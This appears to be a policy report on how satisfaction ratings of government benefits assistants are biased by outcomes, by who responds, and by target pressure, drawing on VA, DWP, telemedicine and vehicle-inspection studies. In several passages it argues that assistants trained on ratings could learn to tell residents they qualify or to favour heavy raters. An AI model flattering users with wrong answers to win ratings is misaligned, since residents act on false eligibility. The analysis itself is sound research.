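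In the notes for the last quarter of fiscal year 2022, staff reported that veterans who had won on every issue gave significantly more positive feedback than veterans who had lost on every issue. They reported the same result a quarter later. They added that this had a large effect on overall satisfaction, because the share of reviews that veterans win "is and will remain low".

The staff therefore did not expect scores to rise over time. They saw no reason for veterans to start winning many more reviews, and they expected the offices that make the first decisions to improve. If those offices make fewer mistakes, reviewers will have fewer to correct, and a larger share of the veterans who ask for a review will lose. The department's satisfaction score could then fall even though its work had improved.

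If 88 percent of winners and 51 percent of losers are satisfied, as in the British figures, and the share of winners drops from 60 to 40 percent, overall satisfaction falls from about 73 to 66 percent even though staff treat everyone exactly as before. A similar shift may have contributed to the falling ratings of Canada's AI Answers, if people in the later trials got more unwelcome answers, but the Canadian office has not published the figures that would show this.

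The VA's evidence is thin. In the first quarter of fiscal year 2023, its dashboard had decision results for only 8.8 percent of cases because of a long-standing fault in the data supply. The department received 1,205 survey responses about higher-level reviews that quarter, so results would be available for about 106 respondents if the same share applied. The notes don't include the size of the ratings gap between winners and losers, or show whether the cases with results were typical. The forecast's arithmetic still holds if losing does lower ratings.

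The VA also found that veterans who had an informal conference, a conversation with the VA about their case that they could request, were more satisfied. About half of the respondents had one. These veterans may also have won more often, but the notes don't cover that. The department still treated the conferences as something it could improve, and planned a better scheduling system and automatic updates for veterans waiting on a review.

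### Can fair treatment make up for bad news?

Psychologists have long argued that people care about more than winning. *The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience*, an early paper on the subject, observed that judges assume defendants' opinions of their experience in court depend on the sentence, and that police officers assume drivers dislike them for writing tickets. Research on procedural fairness, which is how fair people think the process was, apart from its result, challenges both assumptions. People's sense of procedural fairness depends on whether they could tell their side, whether the official seemed unbiased and honest, and whether anyone explained the decision and treated them with respect.

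Tyler (1988), in *What Is Procedural Justice*, interviewed 652 Chicago residents who had recently called the police, been stopped by them or gone to court. People who thought the process was fair were more satisfied and thought better of the authorities. They judged fairness partly by the quality of the decision and the chance to get errors corrected, not just by how politely they were treated. Casper, Tyler and Fisher, in *Procedural Justice in Felony Cases*, found that perceived fairness also appeared to influence satisfaction among people facing serious criminal charges, in an analysis that accounted for the actual outcome. Tyler and Meares (2014), in *The Jurisprudence of Procedural Justice*, argue that fair procedure matters more to the public than whether people agree with a decision.

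For ratings, the most useful question is whether fair treatment shrinks the gap between winners and losers. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed 45 independent samples, covering events such as layoffs, pay freezes and arbitration hearings, and concluded that it usually does. Fair procedure made the most difference to people who had done badly, and the result made the most difference to people who thought the procedure unfair. In a simple form:

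reaction = a × outcome + b × fairness − c × (outcome × fairness)

The last term makes the outcome matter less as fairness rises. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 4, c is 3, and outcome and fairness each range from 0 to 1. Winning then adds four points to a person's reaction after a completely unfair process, but only one after a completely fair one.

One of the experiments in the review measured people's reactions by how much money they stole. Participants did a clerical task, and some got less pay than their work deserved. The researcher also varied how soundly he had measured their performance and how considerately he treated them. Participants stole the most when unfair pay came with unfair treatment. *Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity on Victims and Survivors* (1994) reports the most optimistic result. Its three studies of layoffs covered people who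 had lost their jobs, people who had kept them, and people who knew they would soon lose them. Among those who considered the procedure fair, reactions did not depend on how bad the outcome was.

There are three reasons to be careful about applying this to ratings. First, many of these studies measured fairness by asking people about it after they knew the result. In the NatCen survey, 90 percent of winners but only 59 percent of losers felt the assessor had listened. If losing makes a process seem unfair, the losers who still call it fair may just be the ones who took the news well, so an agency can't assume that fairer treatment would change the others' minds.

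The studies measured such different things that Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not calculate an average effect. Their review supports the direction of the pattern, but an agency can't use it to estimate how many points a fair process would recover.

The wording of the rating question also matters. The same review cites earlier research in which fair procedure had more influence on people's opinion of an institution, while the outcome had more influence on their satisfaction with the result. A "Was this helpful?" button under an answer about eligibility seems closer to a question about the result. Responses to a yearly survey about trust in the benefits office would probably depend more on fair treatment.

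An experiment from the University of Konstanz avoids the problem of memory by randomly assigning who heard good news and who heard a considerate official. Eckhard and Friedrich (2022), in *Linguistic Features of Public Service Encounters*, asked 1,402 people representative of the German population to imagine visiting a social office about a rent allowance during the pandemic and to listen to a recording of an official's reply. They analyzed the 1,272 who listened to the full recording. The official ended by telling participants that they were probably eligible or probably ineligible. This tentative answer is closer to what a government assistant does than a final decision on a claim would be.

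The researchers also varied how she spoke. In some recordings she used plainer words and explained the reasons behind the rules. In others she was warmer: she made small talk, sympathized with the person's situation and offered further help. Some recordings combined both styles, and the rest used neither. Participants then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10.

Good news raised satisfaction by 0.95 points on average. Warm language raised it by 1.27, and warm language with fuller explanation raised it by 1.59. People who heard bad news with both warm language and fuller explanation gave an average rating of 6.88, higher than the 6.25 from people who heard good news from an official who used neither.

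This result is encouraging, but considerate language raised ratings after good news as well as bad, so a considerate approval still got higher ratings than a considerate refusal. The main analysis estimated one average effect of the decision across all styles of speech, so it can't show whether considerate language narrowed the gap between approvals and refusals, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld would predict. The participants also had no rent allowance to lose, and the decision would probably matter more to people with real money at stake.

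The interviews with British claimants suggest that good treatment by the assessor helped some people accept getting nothing, but those who had firmly expected an award tended to be dissatisfied however the assessor had behaved. The NatCen figures are consistent with this, since about half of the people who lost out were still satisfied with the assessment. Good treatment can probably offset a meaningful part of the drop in ratings that bad news causes, and in minor matters it may offset most of it. It is unlikely to eliminate the drop when people are refused a disability benefit.

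Teaching an assistant to deliver bad news kindly might raise its overall ratings a good deal. But people would probably still rate a kind yes higher than an equally kind no, so training on ratings would still favor saying yes, as in the heating allowance example. None of these studies involved a chatbot, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown. Sympathy from software may also please people less than sympathy from a person.

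In the Konstanz results, plainer words and fuller reasons, without the warmth, raised satisfaction by only 0.25 points, which could easily be chance, although listeners rated that version about one point higher for clarity. Warmth raised people's sense that they understood the official's actions and decisions by 1.18 points, while the version that explained the reasons raised it by 0.64. An agency that chose between answers by satisfaction alone could end up with an assistant that sympathizes more and explains less, and residents might feel better informed as a result.

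## Whose ratings are counted, and whose are missing?

Many people who need help with benefits never reach an agency's assistant, and most of those who do leave no rating. Some raters misreport what they think, out of fear, politeness or habit. An organized group could also flood an assistant with ratings that have little to do with its answers. These problems have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others.

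### How silence changes the score

Response bias is the error that arises when people who leave ratings differ from those who don't, or when raters misreport their view. If everyone who responds is honest, a standard formula gives the size of the error:

bias in the raters' average = covariance between the chance of responding and the rating ÷ average response rate

The covariance measures how much the chance of responding rises or falls with the rating. It is zero if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond, and positive if satisfied users are more likely to respond.

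Suppose that 600 of an assistant's 1,000 users are satisfied. If 10 percent of the satisfied users and 5 percent of the dissatisfied users leave ratings, the agency gets 60 good ratings and 20 bad ones, for a score of 75 percent. This means 6 percent of all users are satisfied and left ratings. If responding had nothing to do with satisfaction, that share would be 8 percent (the average response rate) times 60 percent, or 4.8 percent. The difference of 1.2 percentage points is the covariance in the formula, and dividing it by the 8 percent response rate gives a bias of 15 points.

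If the response rates are reversed, the agency gets 30 good ratings and 40 bad ones, and the score is 43 percent, even though the assistant and its answers are the same in both cases.

A bigger audience wouldn't correct the score, which would still be 75 percent with a million users who had the same habits. Doubling both response rates, to 20 and 10 percent, wouldn't change it because the score depends on the ratio between them. A low response rate therefore doesn't prove that a score is wrong, though it leaves more room for error.

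Comparisons between two versions of an assistant are safer. If a second version satisfied 70 percent of users and their rating habits stayed the same, it would score 82 percent against the first version's 75, so the better-liked version would still rank higher. The comparison fails if the new version changes who responds. For example, if a team moved the rating button to the end of a long answer, frustrated users who had already left wouldn't see it, and the score would rise even if nobody was happier.

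### How many people answer

No government is known to have published separate response rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users of an assistant, but overall figures are easier to find. The Government Digital Service has released survey numbers for both GOV.UK Chat pilots, and DWP's *Service Modernisation Customer Experience Survey* (2026) shows how much the response depends on how people are contacted.

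| Survey | People who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat, web pilot | 576 of 10,136 users | 5.7% |
| GOV.UK Chat, app pilot | 45 of 641 users | 7.0% |
| VA higher-level reviews, first quarter of fiscal year 2022 | 890 of 4,214 surveyed | 21.1% |
| VA education call center, same quarter | 2,019 of 46,963 surveyed | 4.3% |
| DWP by phone, spring 2025 | – | 22% |
| DWP by email, spring 2025 | – | 6% |
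| DWP by letter with a web link, spring 2025 | – | 3% |

GDS doesn't report how many users it invited, so the response rate among those invited may have been higher. Heavier users were overrepresented in the web survey. The 576 people who answered it had asked 2,135 questions, or about 3.7 each, while the other users averaged about 2.3. They may have come back because they liked the assistant, which would make the survey too favorable. Or they may have had to rephrase questions that it couldn't answer, which GDS noticed happening in that pilot, and the survey would then be too harsh.

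A chatbot exchange is more like a quick phone call than a months-long dispute over a disability claim, so the 4 percent response rate from the VA's call center is probably a better guide to what an assistant can expect than the 21 percent from its reviews. The VA's later figures can't be used to calculate a response rate. For the next two quarters, it left the number of surveys offered blank or entered zero. For the two after that, it listed the same number of surveys offered as responses received, which would mean that every veteran offered a survey replied. Staff probably entered the number of responses twice.

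The VA has also examined who doesn't reply. The Veterans Benefits Administration's *Voice of the Veteran Line of Business Tracking Study* (2015) analyzed two disability compensation surveys that the research company J.D. Power ran for the VA. One went to a random sample of veterans who had received a decision in the past 30 days. It included people the VA had turned down, but only if they weren't appealing, which probably excluded some of the angriest.

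About 22 percent of the sample replied. Veterans aged 18 to 36 made up 42 percent of those who did not reply and only 10 percent of those who did. Those who replied in this age group were also less satisfied, with an average score of 634 on a scale from 100 to 1,000, compared with 692 for veterans aged 69 or over. J.D. Power weighted the replies to match the whole sample's mix of ages, races, regions and periods of war service, which lowered the overall score from 663 to 654. In the other survey, of veterans who had started receiving payments 6 to 18 months earlier, 25 percent replied and weighting lowered the score from 630 to 622. The company concluded that non-response had no meaningful effect.

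That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The weighted score is right only if young veterans who ignored the survey felt the same as those who answered it, and there are no ratings from the first group to check this. If the 78 percent who did not respond would have scored the VA 50 points lower on average than those who did, the true score would have been about 624, and the analysis would not have detected the difference. The study's 2-point margin of error covers only random sampling error, and weighting alone moved the score by more than four times that much.

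J.D. Power also left award size out of its weighting, although in the first survey satisfaction varied more with award size than with any other characteristic. Veterans with awards of $500 or less gave an average score of 635, and those with more than $1,500 gave 722. Veterans with larger awards were underrepresented among the respondents, so weighting by award size alone would have raised the overall score by about 5 points. The errors partly offset each other in this case, but an agency can't count on that.

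### Does the British survey leave out people who were refused?

An agency can also miss unhappy people when it chooses whom to survey. DWP surveys benefit claimants throughout the year and reported 87 percent satisfaction for 2024–25. If the survey left out people whose claims DWP had refused, that figure would be hard to compare with ratings of an assistant that tells people they don't qualify.

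According to a footnote in DWP (2025), new claimants of Disability Living Allowance for children entered the sample only if their claims had started after a decision. This excluded families DWP had just turned down. The report doesn't explain how DWP treated refused applicants for the seven other benefits.

For the survey that this one replaced in 2019, staff removed refused claims when they drew the sample, and had done so for every benefit since 2015–16, according to DWP's *Methodological note* (2020). The survey could still include a few claimants whom DWP refused between the sampling and the interview. DWP's separate survey on modernizing its services similarly sampled only people with open awards for most benefits, and it put people disputing decisions in their own group. The main survey probably still leaves out most refused applicants, but its published notes establish this only for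 the child benefit.

An older edition, *DWP claimant service and experience survey 2012* (Howat, Norden and Romanou, 2013), still included people whose claims for two disability benefits DWP had refused. Of the 380 refused claimants, 61 percent were satisfied. Satisfaction with Disability Living Allowance was 81 percent with refused claimants included and 86 percent among people awarded the benefit. DWP could have raised this figure by five percentage points by leaving out refused claimants, without improving the service.

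Scotland, by contrast, also surveys unsuccessful applicants. For its *Client Satisfaction Survey 2024-2025* (2025), Social Security Scotland invited everyone who had received an application decision, a transferred award or a payment during the year, and got 36,589 responses. The Scottish Government's *Devolved disability benefits* breaks down some of the answers by application result. Among people who had been in contact with staff, 91 percent of successful applicants and 50 percent of unsuccessful ones felt that staff trusted them. The combined figure was 82 percent, so leaving out the unsuccessful applicants would have raised it by about nine points.

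Surveys of people who already receive a benefit leave out anyone who was wrongly told by an assistant that they didn't qualify and then didn't apply. A rating button inside the chat can reach these people because it appears whether the answer is yes or no.

### People who never reach the assistant

People who don't use the assistant can't press the button, and they differ from those who do. In DWP's 2024–25 survey, 95 percent of claimants had internet access, compared with 80 percent of people on Pension Credit, a top-up for pensioners with low incomes. Having access also doesn't mean people can use government services online without help. Only 39 percent of Pension Credit claimants could have done so, compared with 81 percent of people on the ordinary State Pension.

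Disability makes a difference too. Among people on Employment and Support Allowance, which is for those whose health limits their work, 47 percent could have managed online alone and another 31 percent with help. If a daughter types her father's question into an assistant, she may also rate the answer, and the rating then reflects how easy the answer was for her.

The choice of device narrows the group further. GDS ran its app pilot through TestFlight, Apple's system for testing unfinished apps, so nobody with an Android phone could take part. The public launch also began with users of the GOV.UK app, who are probably more comfortable with online services than the average claimant.

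Language can exclude people from the ratings completely. Researchers at the Rutgers School of Communication and Information checked the websites that 50 US states and 6 territories run for SNAP, the federal program that helps low-income families buy food. Only 11 had a chatbot, and only 4 of those supported Spanish. The chatbots often failed to interpret nuanced questions, especially in Spanish, and some gave users no way to leave feedback. A Spanish speaker who gave up on one of the seven chatbots without Spanish support would leave no bad rating.

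### Ratings that people don't mean

Even if every user replied, the score could still be inaccurate. If 80 of the 400 dissatisfied users in the earlier example tapped yes to be polite, the score would be 68 percent instead of 60. The covariance formula would show no bias, because it treats every rating as accurate.

People are most likely to give polite ratings when a person is listening. The VA's study notes that phone surveys are prone to social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A chatbot has no interviewer, which should reduce this tendency, though people may still feel awkward criticizing software after receiving a kind reply. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. "Was this helpful?" suggests yes, whereas a choice between "I know what to do next" and "I still need help" doesn't suggest either answer.

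Fear of complaining is harder to deal with. A resident who has asked about undeclared work or an expired visa may not want to attach a complaint to that conversation, and may tap thumbs-up or leave no rating. How often this happens with government assistants is unknown. There is a faint hint in the DWP survey, where 79 percent of people who preferred not to give their ethnicity were satisfied, against 87 percent overall. But that group had only 202 people, and DWP found no statistically significant difference between it and any of the ethnic groups.

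For its older survey, DWP hired the research company Kantar, which kept claimants' contact details separate from their answers and gave DWP only anonymous responses. DWP couldn't tell who had taken part, but Kantar could still check which groups were missing. An agency could do the same by having an outside body hold its assistant's ratings, though it would still have to convince residents that the separation was real.

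Organized campaigns could do more damage to an assistant than to a survey, because few genuine users leave ratings. In the example with 60 good ratings and 20 bad ones, 40 coordinated thumbs-down would cut the score from 75 to 50 percent. If all 1,000 users had rated honestly, those 40 ratings would cut the score only from 60 to 58 percent. A campaign could also raise scores, for instance by praising every answer that tells people they qualify for a particular benefit.

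This danger is hypothetical for government assistants, but it could arise more easily on America.gov. People can use America.gov without an account, so GSA may struggle to limit each person to one rating, and the assistant's answer about the 2020 election has already drawn political attention. Outsiders may also end up in ordinary surveys. In Social Security Scotland's *Client Survey Report supplementary*, 4 percent of respondents answered no to every question about whether they had dealt with the agency's benefits. The agency suggests that they misread the questions or weren't clients. There is no sign that they acted together.

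### How training favors the people who respond

Unless developers adjust for it, a reward model learns equally from each rating, so a group's influence depends on its share of the ratings rather than its share of the users. In the VA's survey of recent decisions, about 44 percent of the sampled veterans aged 69 or over replied, compared with 6 percent of those aged 18 to 36. If the VA had trained a reward model on those replies without adjusting for this, the older group would have had about seven times as much influence per sampled veteran as the younger group.

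Uneven response rates could reverse a majority. Suppose an assistant for veterans can answer a question by giving either a phone number or a link to an online form. All the veterans aged 69 or over prefer the number, all those aged 18 to 36 prefer the link, and everyone in between is evenly split. The younger group made up 35 percent of the VA's sample and the older group 13 percent, so the link would win if everyone in the sample replied. Among the veterans who did reply, the older group made up 28 percent and the younger group 10 percent, so training on the ratings from those replies would teach the assistant to give the phone number.

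The imbalance does less harm when groups ask about different things. A reward model takes the question as input along with the answer, so it can learn one pattern for questions about pensions and another for questions about student grants. The imbalance does the most harm when people from different groups type the same question and nothing in the text shows who they are.

The text shows which language a person used, but that doesn't help much if there are few ratings in that language. A reward model trained on 10,000 English ratings and 50 Spanish ones would have to predict Spanish speakers' reactions largely from how English speakers rate answers. If the Spanish answers were worse, Spanish speakers might leave and supply even fewer ratings in the next round. This is only a prediction, but it would follow naturally from the shortage of Spanish chatbots.

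The same could happen with disability. In DWP's survey, 80 percent of people with both physical and mental health conditions were satisfied, compared with 91 percent of those with no long-term condition. DWP doesn't report whether people with health conditions are also less likely to respond. If they were, a team relying on ratings would hear too few complaints about long answers or confusing steps, and each round of training would favor users who can cope with such answers.

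Agencies can't correct for missing ratings by guessing the direction of the bias. The ONS, Britain's national statistics office, reports that younger people and ethnic minorities are less likely to take part in government surveys. Young veterans gave the VA its lowest scores, and in Social Security Scotland's *2022 2023 Client Survey Report*, people aged 16 to 25 and people with a communication need were among the least positive. But DWP's claimants under 35 were more satisfied than those aged 35 to 60. Having too few young raters would probably make the VA and Social Security Scotland look better than they were, and could make DWP look worse.

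### What the remedies can fix

Random invitations are the best place to start. The agency picks conversations at random and asks only those users for a rating, instead of showing every user a button. Outsiders can't volunteer, which makes a campaign to skew the ratings much harder, and the heaviest users no longer get dozens of votes each. But the agency can't make people reply. The VA's sample was random, and the age gap among those who answered was still very large.

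Agencies can get more people to respond by using phone calls, reminders or money. DWP got more than three times the response by phone that it got by email, though people tend to give kinder ratings to a live interviewer. In May 2025 the ONS piloted payments of £10 to people aged 16 to 29 and to underrepresented ethnic minorities. DWP's *The Universal Credit Survey 2025* (2026) included a trial of shopping vouchers for people on Britain's main working-age benefit. Such payments are practical for a sample of a few hundred users, but hardly for every chat. They also don't get everyone to answer. In a survey of 600 University of Washington students cited in the VA's study, researchers offered money and made five attempts, and 77 percent answered.

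Weighting corrects the mix of people who did answer. Each rating gets a weight:

weight = group's share of all users ÷ group's share of raters

In the VA's survey, a reply from a veteran aged 18 to 36 would get a weight of about 3.5 (35 ÷ 10), and one from a veteran aged 69 or over would get a weight of a little less than 0.5 (13 ÷ 28). Developers can use the same weights when they train a reward model, which would restore the younger veterans' majority in the example of the phone number and the link.

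To weight ratings, the agency has to know who its users are. DWP weights by age, gender, type of benefit, length of claim and reason for contact, all of which it holds on file. An assistant that people use without an account has little of this information, so the privacy that may encourage honest ratings also makes them harder to correct. Large weights also make the result less stable, because a few unusual replies can swing it when each counts 3.5 times. Weighting cannot correct for a group with no raters, such as refused applicants who were never invited to take the survey.

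Weighting also fails when satisfaction affects who responds. Suppose that in every age group, 60 percent of users are satisfied, and satisfied users are twice as likely as dissatisfied ones to leave a rating. Each group's score is then 75 percent, and weighting by age leaves the average at 75 percent instead of 60.

Following up the people who didn't respond can catch this error. In the original example, 80 users left ratings and 920 didn't. Of those 920, 540 were satisfied, or about 59 percent. If the agency phoned a random 100 of them and all of them answered honestly, it would expect to find about 59 satisfied. Combining the two groups in proportion to their size gives:

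0.08 × 75 + 0.92 × 59 = about 60 percent

That is the true figure, and getting it takes only 100 phone calls. In practice, some people would refuse again, and they may be the most distrustful. Others would have received an official decision since the chat, which could change how they remember it. The agency would also need contact details and a way to persuade people that their answers wouldn't affect their claims. Even a perfect follow-up would collect only users' opinions of the answers, and users who were wrongly told yes and believed it might still be pleased with the answer.

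An agency that wants to hear from people who never open the assistant has to reach them elsewhere, for example at benefit offices, on phone lines or through charities. Its existing surveys may miss some of them too. DWP's survey on modernizing its services excluded anyone with neither a phone number nor an email address, and its older satisfaction survey left out prisoners, people over 90 and people registered at a Jobcentre's address because they were considered homeless. Someone who sleeps rough and has no phone could be missing from both the assistant's ratings and the survey an agency might use to check those ratings.

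## What happened when satisfaction became a target for human staff?

A skewed satisfaction score does little harm while nobody acts on it. It can do more harm when employers use it to pay or rank staff, or when customers can go elsewhere, because staff then gain by giving people what they want. British disability assessors, American telemedicine doctors and vehicle inspectors in New York have all worked under some version of this pressure. The evidence that it changed their work is very weak for the assessors, mixed for the doctors and fairly strong for the inspectors.

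### British assessors and the 90 percent target

Private contractors carry out most of DWP's disability assessments and write the reports that DWP uses to decide claims. According to a 2022 parliamentary answer, *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* (Parallel Parliament), the contracts set satisfaction targets of 90 percent for the two companies assessing PIP claimants and 92 percent for the company assessing capability for work. Outside firms ran the surveys and tried to reach claimants soon after the assessment, before DWP had decided the claim. DWP reviewed the scores but had not asked for an independent audit of the surveys.

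In a 2020 answer, which Parallel Parliament published under the same title, DWP reported that both PIP contractors had consistently beaten the 90 percent satisfaction target since measurement began in 2016. DWP's own survey found 82 percent of PIP claimants satisfied in 2017–18, even after excluding refused claims. But that survey asked about the whole service, not just the assessment, so the gap doesn't prove that the contractors' scores were inflated.

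The House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee was much harsher in 2018. In *A lack of trust in PIP and ESA assessments*, it concluded that none of the contractors had ever met key performance targets, and that doubts about accuracy were central to claimants' distrust. One claimant said an assessor had recorded full movement in their toes without asking them to take off their winter boots. But the committee's chair, Frank Field, accepted that assessments worked adequately for most claimants, according to Wired-Gov's *PIP, ESA trust deficit fails claimants and the public purse* (2018).

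A contractor can please nine claimants in ten and still write poor reports, because claimants rate the meeting, not the report. The committee had to ask DWP to start giving claimants a copy of the report. DWP's statistics for the inquiry, *Work and Pensions Select Committee* (2017), show that auditors checked random samples of reports. The capability assessment contract required 95 percent of reports to meet the standard, and the contractor had improved every year but had not reached that level.

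The audits were also an imperfect check on accuracy. DWP pointed out that a report could fail for using too many abbreviations even if its recommendation was sound. But according to JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a PIP report containing "clinically improbable advice" could still pass as acceptable.

Reviews and appeals give another indication of how often the process went wrong. The National Audit Office's *Transforming health assessments for disability benefits* (2023) found that 12 percent of initial PIP decisions made between April 2018 and March 2022 changed after a review or appeal. The assessor wasn't necessarily at fault in every case, since claimants can submit new evidence when they challenge a decision. The figure also leaves out mistakes in cases where the claimant gave up.

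There is no good evidence that the satisfaction target made assessments worse. Quality was already poor before PIP satisfaction measurement began. Public Sector Executive's *MPs warn of 'serious failings' in disability benefits assessments* (2016) reports that contractors met only 13 percent of their targets for report quality between September 2014 and August 2015. By 2023, the National Audit Office found them close to or above their quality targets. No similar contractors worked without a satisfaction target, so nobody can tell whether the target helped, hurt or had no effect. But the contractors' scores show that a provider can meet a satisfaction target while missing a quality target.

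The timing of the surveys may also have prevented harm. Claimants gave their ratings before they knew the decision, so an assessor could raise the score by being polite but not by recommending an award. Ratings of an assistant lack this protection when its answer tells people whether they qualify.

It is unclear whether missing the satisfaction target cost the contractors money. *Schedule 2.2 Performance Levels*, part of the contract for capability assessments, sets out how DWP penalizes missed targets in general. DWP multiplies the number of failures by a weighting and converts the resulting points into a deduction. The Big Issue found through a freedom of information request that the three companies were fined £16.2 million in 2018–19, though not necessarily for anything to do with satisfaction.

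DWP's more recent *Service Credit Mechanism*, from 2024, ties claimants' experience to a penalty scheme more directly. The paper covers a supplier of some 2,500 agents who review benefit cases, and its service levels include a "consistent, positive and empathetic" claimant experience. An agency could use it as a model for a similar clause in an AI supplier's contract.

### Antibiotics and five-star ratings

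Viruses cause most colds and cases of bronchitis, so antibiotics usually don't help, and overusing them breeds resistant bacteria. Many patients want antibiotics anyway. On telemedicine platforms, patients see a doctor online and then rate the visit, often out of five stars. Kathryn Martinez of the Cleveland Clinic told Advisory Board (2018) that such ratings give doctors a reason to do things that aren't medically necessary. Martinez and her colleagues noted that platforms usually judge doctors by their percentile, and that patients may notice the difference between 4.7 and 4.9 stars.

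Their 2018 study of visits to 85 doctors for respiratory infections compared the satisfaction of patients who were prescribed antibiotics with that of other patients. HealthExec summarizes it in *RTI patients prescribed antibiotics during virtual visits more satisfied than others*. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison at a company that trains its clinicians to avoid unnecessary antibiotics and to explain why.

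| | Martinez and colleagues, 2013–2016 | Kambam and colleagues, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits analyzed | 8,437 | 47,695 |
| Visits ending with an antibiotic | 66.1% | 14.8% |
| Five stars after an antibiotic | 90.9% | 97.7% |
| Five stars after another medicine | 86.0% | 95.6% |
| Five stars after no prescription | 72.5% | 92.4% |

The first study suggests that doctors get lower ratings when they refuse antibiotics, but that the drop is smaller if they prescribe another medicine. Suppose that ratings depended only on the prescription, and that every doctor on the platform stopped prescribing antibiotics. If the patients who would have received antibiotics got nothing instead, the share of five-star ratings would fall from about 87 to 75 percent. If they got another medicine, such as a cough suppressant, it would fall only to about 83 percent.

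The second study is closer to the problem of wrong answers about benefits because it included only colds, similar infections and bronchitis, for which the researchers consider antibiotics never appropriate. By that standard, every antibiotic prescription was a mistake, yet the published counts give those visits an average of 4.97 stars, compared with 4.83 for visits with no prescription. One-star ratings were rare, but they followed 2.4 percent of visits with no prescription and 0.1 percent of visits with an antibiotic.

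Kambam and colleagues question whether such small differences are meaningful when nearly everyone gives five stars. The differences may not matter much to patients, but a gap of 0.14 stars could easily change a clinician's rank when almost all clinicians average close to five.

Neither study randomly assigned prescriptions, so patients who got antibiotics may have been sicker and more grateful, or may have seen friendlier doctors. A link between antibiotics and ratings also doesn't prove that doctors prescribed antibiotics to get better ratings. However, Kambam and colleagues cite surveys in which clinicians named fear of a bad rating as one reason for overprescribing.

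The results from the company that trained its clinicians are encouraging, because they prescribed few antibiotics and still got five stars on 95 percent of rated visits. But there is no comparison with the same clinicians before training. The narrower range of illnesses could explain part of the difference between the studies, because fewer patients may have expected an antibiotic.

Other research also suggests that good care and high ratings can go together. Healio's *Pediatricians less likely than non-pediatricians to prescribe antibiotics via telemedicine* (2019) describes a study of children's visits in which an antibiotic more than tripled the odds of a five-star rating. Compared with other doctors, pediatricians had less than half the odds of prescribing one, yet 1.5 times the odds of a high rating. They may have been better at explaining their decisions to worried parents, or parents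 may have preferred a specialist.

Studies of in-person care are mixed. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* covered patients with coughs in several countries and found that 95 percent were satisfied. Satisfaction did not differ overall between those who got antibiotics and those who didn't. Only patients who had hoped for antibiotics were less satisfied without them. *Reduction of antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory tract infections in primary care*, a review of trials, includes one that tested an intervention to reduce prescribing. In the intervention group, 76 percent of patients were at least very satisfied, compared with 63 percent in the other group.

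In some trials, patients were asked to wait before using an antibiotic prescription. According to *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics*, satisfaction was about the same as with immediate antibiotics in two trials, but in a third it was 77 percent, compared with 91 percent for immediate antibiotics. Another review, *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, reports that patients were less satisfied at practices with low prescribing rates, but also that information and reassurance were associated with high satisfaction.

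The finding about patients who hoped for antibiotics is probably the most relevant to benefits. Someone with a cough may just want to know that it isn't serious, but someone who asks whether they can claim a heating allowance almost certainly hopes the answer is yes.

Doctors can also make a questionable prescription look correct by changing the diagnosis. *Antibiotic Receipt for Pediatric Telemedicine Visits With Primary Care vs Direct-to-Consumer Vendors* (Wittman, Hoberman and colleagues, 2024) compared 27,686 children's online visits for respiratory infections. Commercial services prescribed antibiotics more often than primary care practices did, and also more often gave a diagnosis that justified them. An auditor who checked only whether the treatment matched the diagnosis would have found little difference between the two. The study doesn't establish that any diagnosis was false, or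 that ratings contributed to these differences.

Kambam and colleagues note that ratings also affect pay more widely in American medicine. Many people worry that hospital doctors will prescribe opioids to keep patients' scores up. The antibiotic studies can't show whether this happens. A hospital survey covers days of care from many people, so one prescription should affect it less than it affects the rating of a nine-minute video call. Doctors also have their own strong reasons to be careful with opioids.

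### Vehicle inspectors who need repeat customers

Drivers in New York State choose which private station tests their car's emissions. The state fixes the price of the test, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere at the time of the main study, so stations can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Most stations also do repairs, so a loyal customer can be worth thousands of dollars a year. No one collects satisfaction scores here, but customers can reward a lenient station by coming back.

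In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analyzed 28 million car tests from 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year. For each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, a station's pass rate was about 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.09 points after the researchers adjusted for mileage, model, age, neighborhood and year. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so an extra 0.07 points means that about one in every 100 failing cars passed instead.

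Cars in areas with many competing stations might have been in better condition. To check, the researchers looked at stations, such as those run by utilities and city governments, that tested only their own organization's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. Nearby competitors did not raise pass rates at these stations. Competitors also made no clear difference to pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

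The most convincing comparison is between older and newer cars, which were tested under different rules. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the codes stored in the car's computer, but this also resets several self-checks that the car completes only after more driving. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could take the test with two checks incomplete, while newer cars could have only one, which made cheating harder. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on those for the newer ones.

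Nobody randomly assigned competitors to stations, and the researchers inferred cheating from the pass rates rather than observing it. But these comparisons make an innocent explanation hard to find, and they are much stronger causal evidence than the studies of assessors or doctors.

The cheating also continued despite penalties. In 2010, the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, with at least one at every station. Based on these audits and customer complaints, it revoked 66 stations' licenses and suspended another 109.

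### How an assistant's situation differs

The antibiotic studies are the closest parallel, because an assistant can't award a benefit but can tell people that they qualify. Patients want a particular answer, usually can't tell a viral infection from a bacterial one, and rate the visit right away. Unlike a driver given an undeserved pass, who gets to keep driving, a resident wrongly told that they qualify may spend weeks on an application and get nothing.

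Residents have few other government assistants to turn to, so an assistant faces little pressure to please them until an agency uses their ratings as a training signal.

A model trained on ratings could respond to small differences in them more reliably than people do. Half of the clinicians in the 2024 study had no more than about 172 visits in the year, so few of them would have noticed a gap of 0.14 stars. A reward model trained on all 47,695 ratings, along with records of the visits, would probably detect it.

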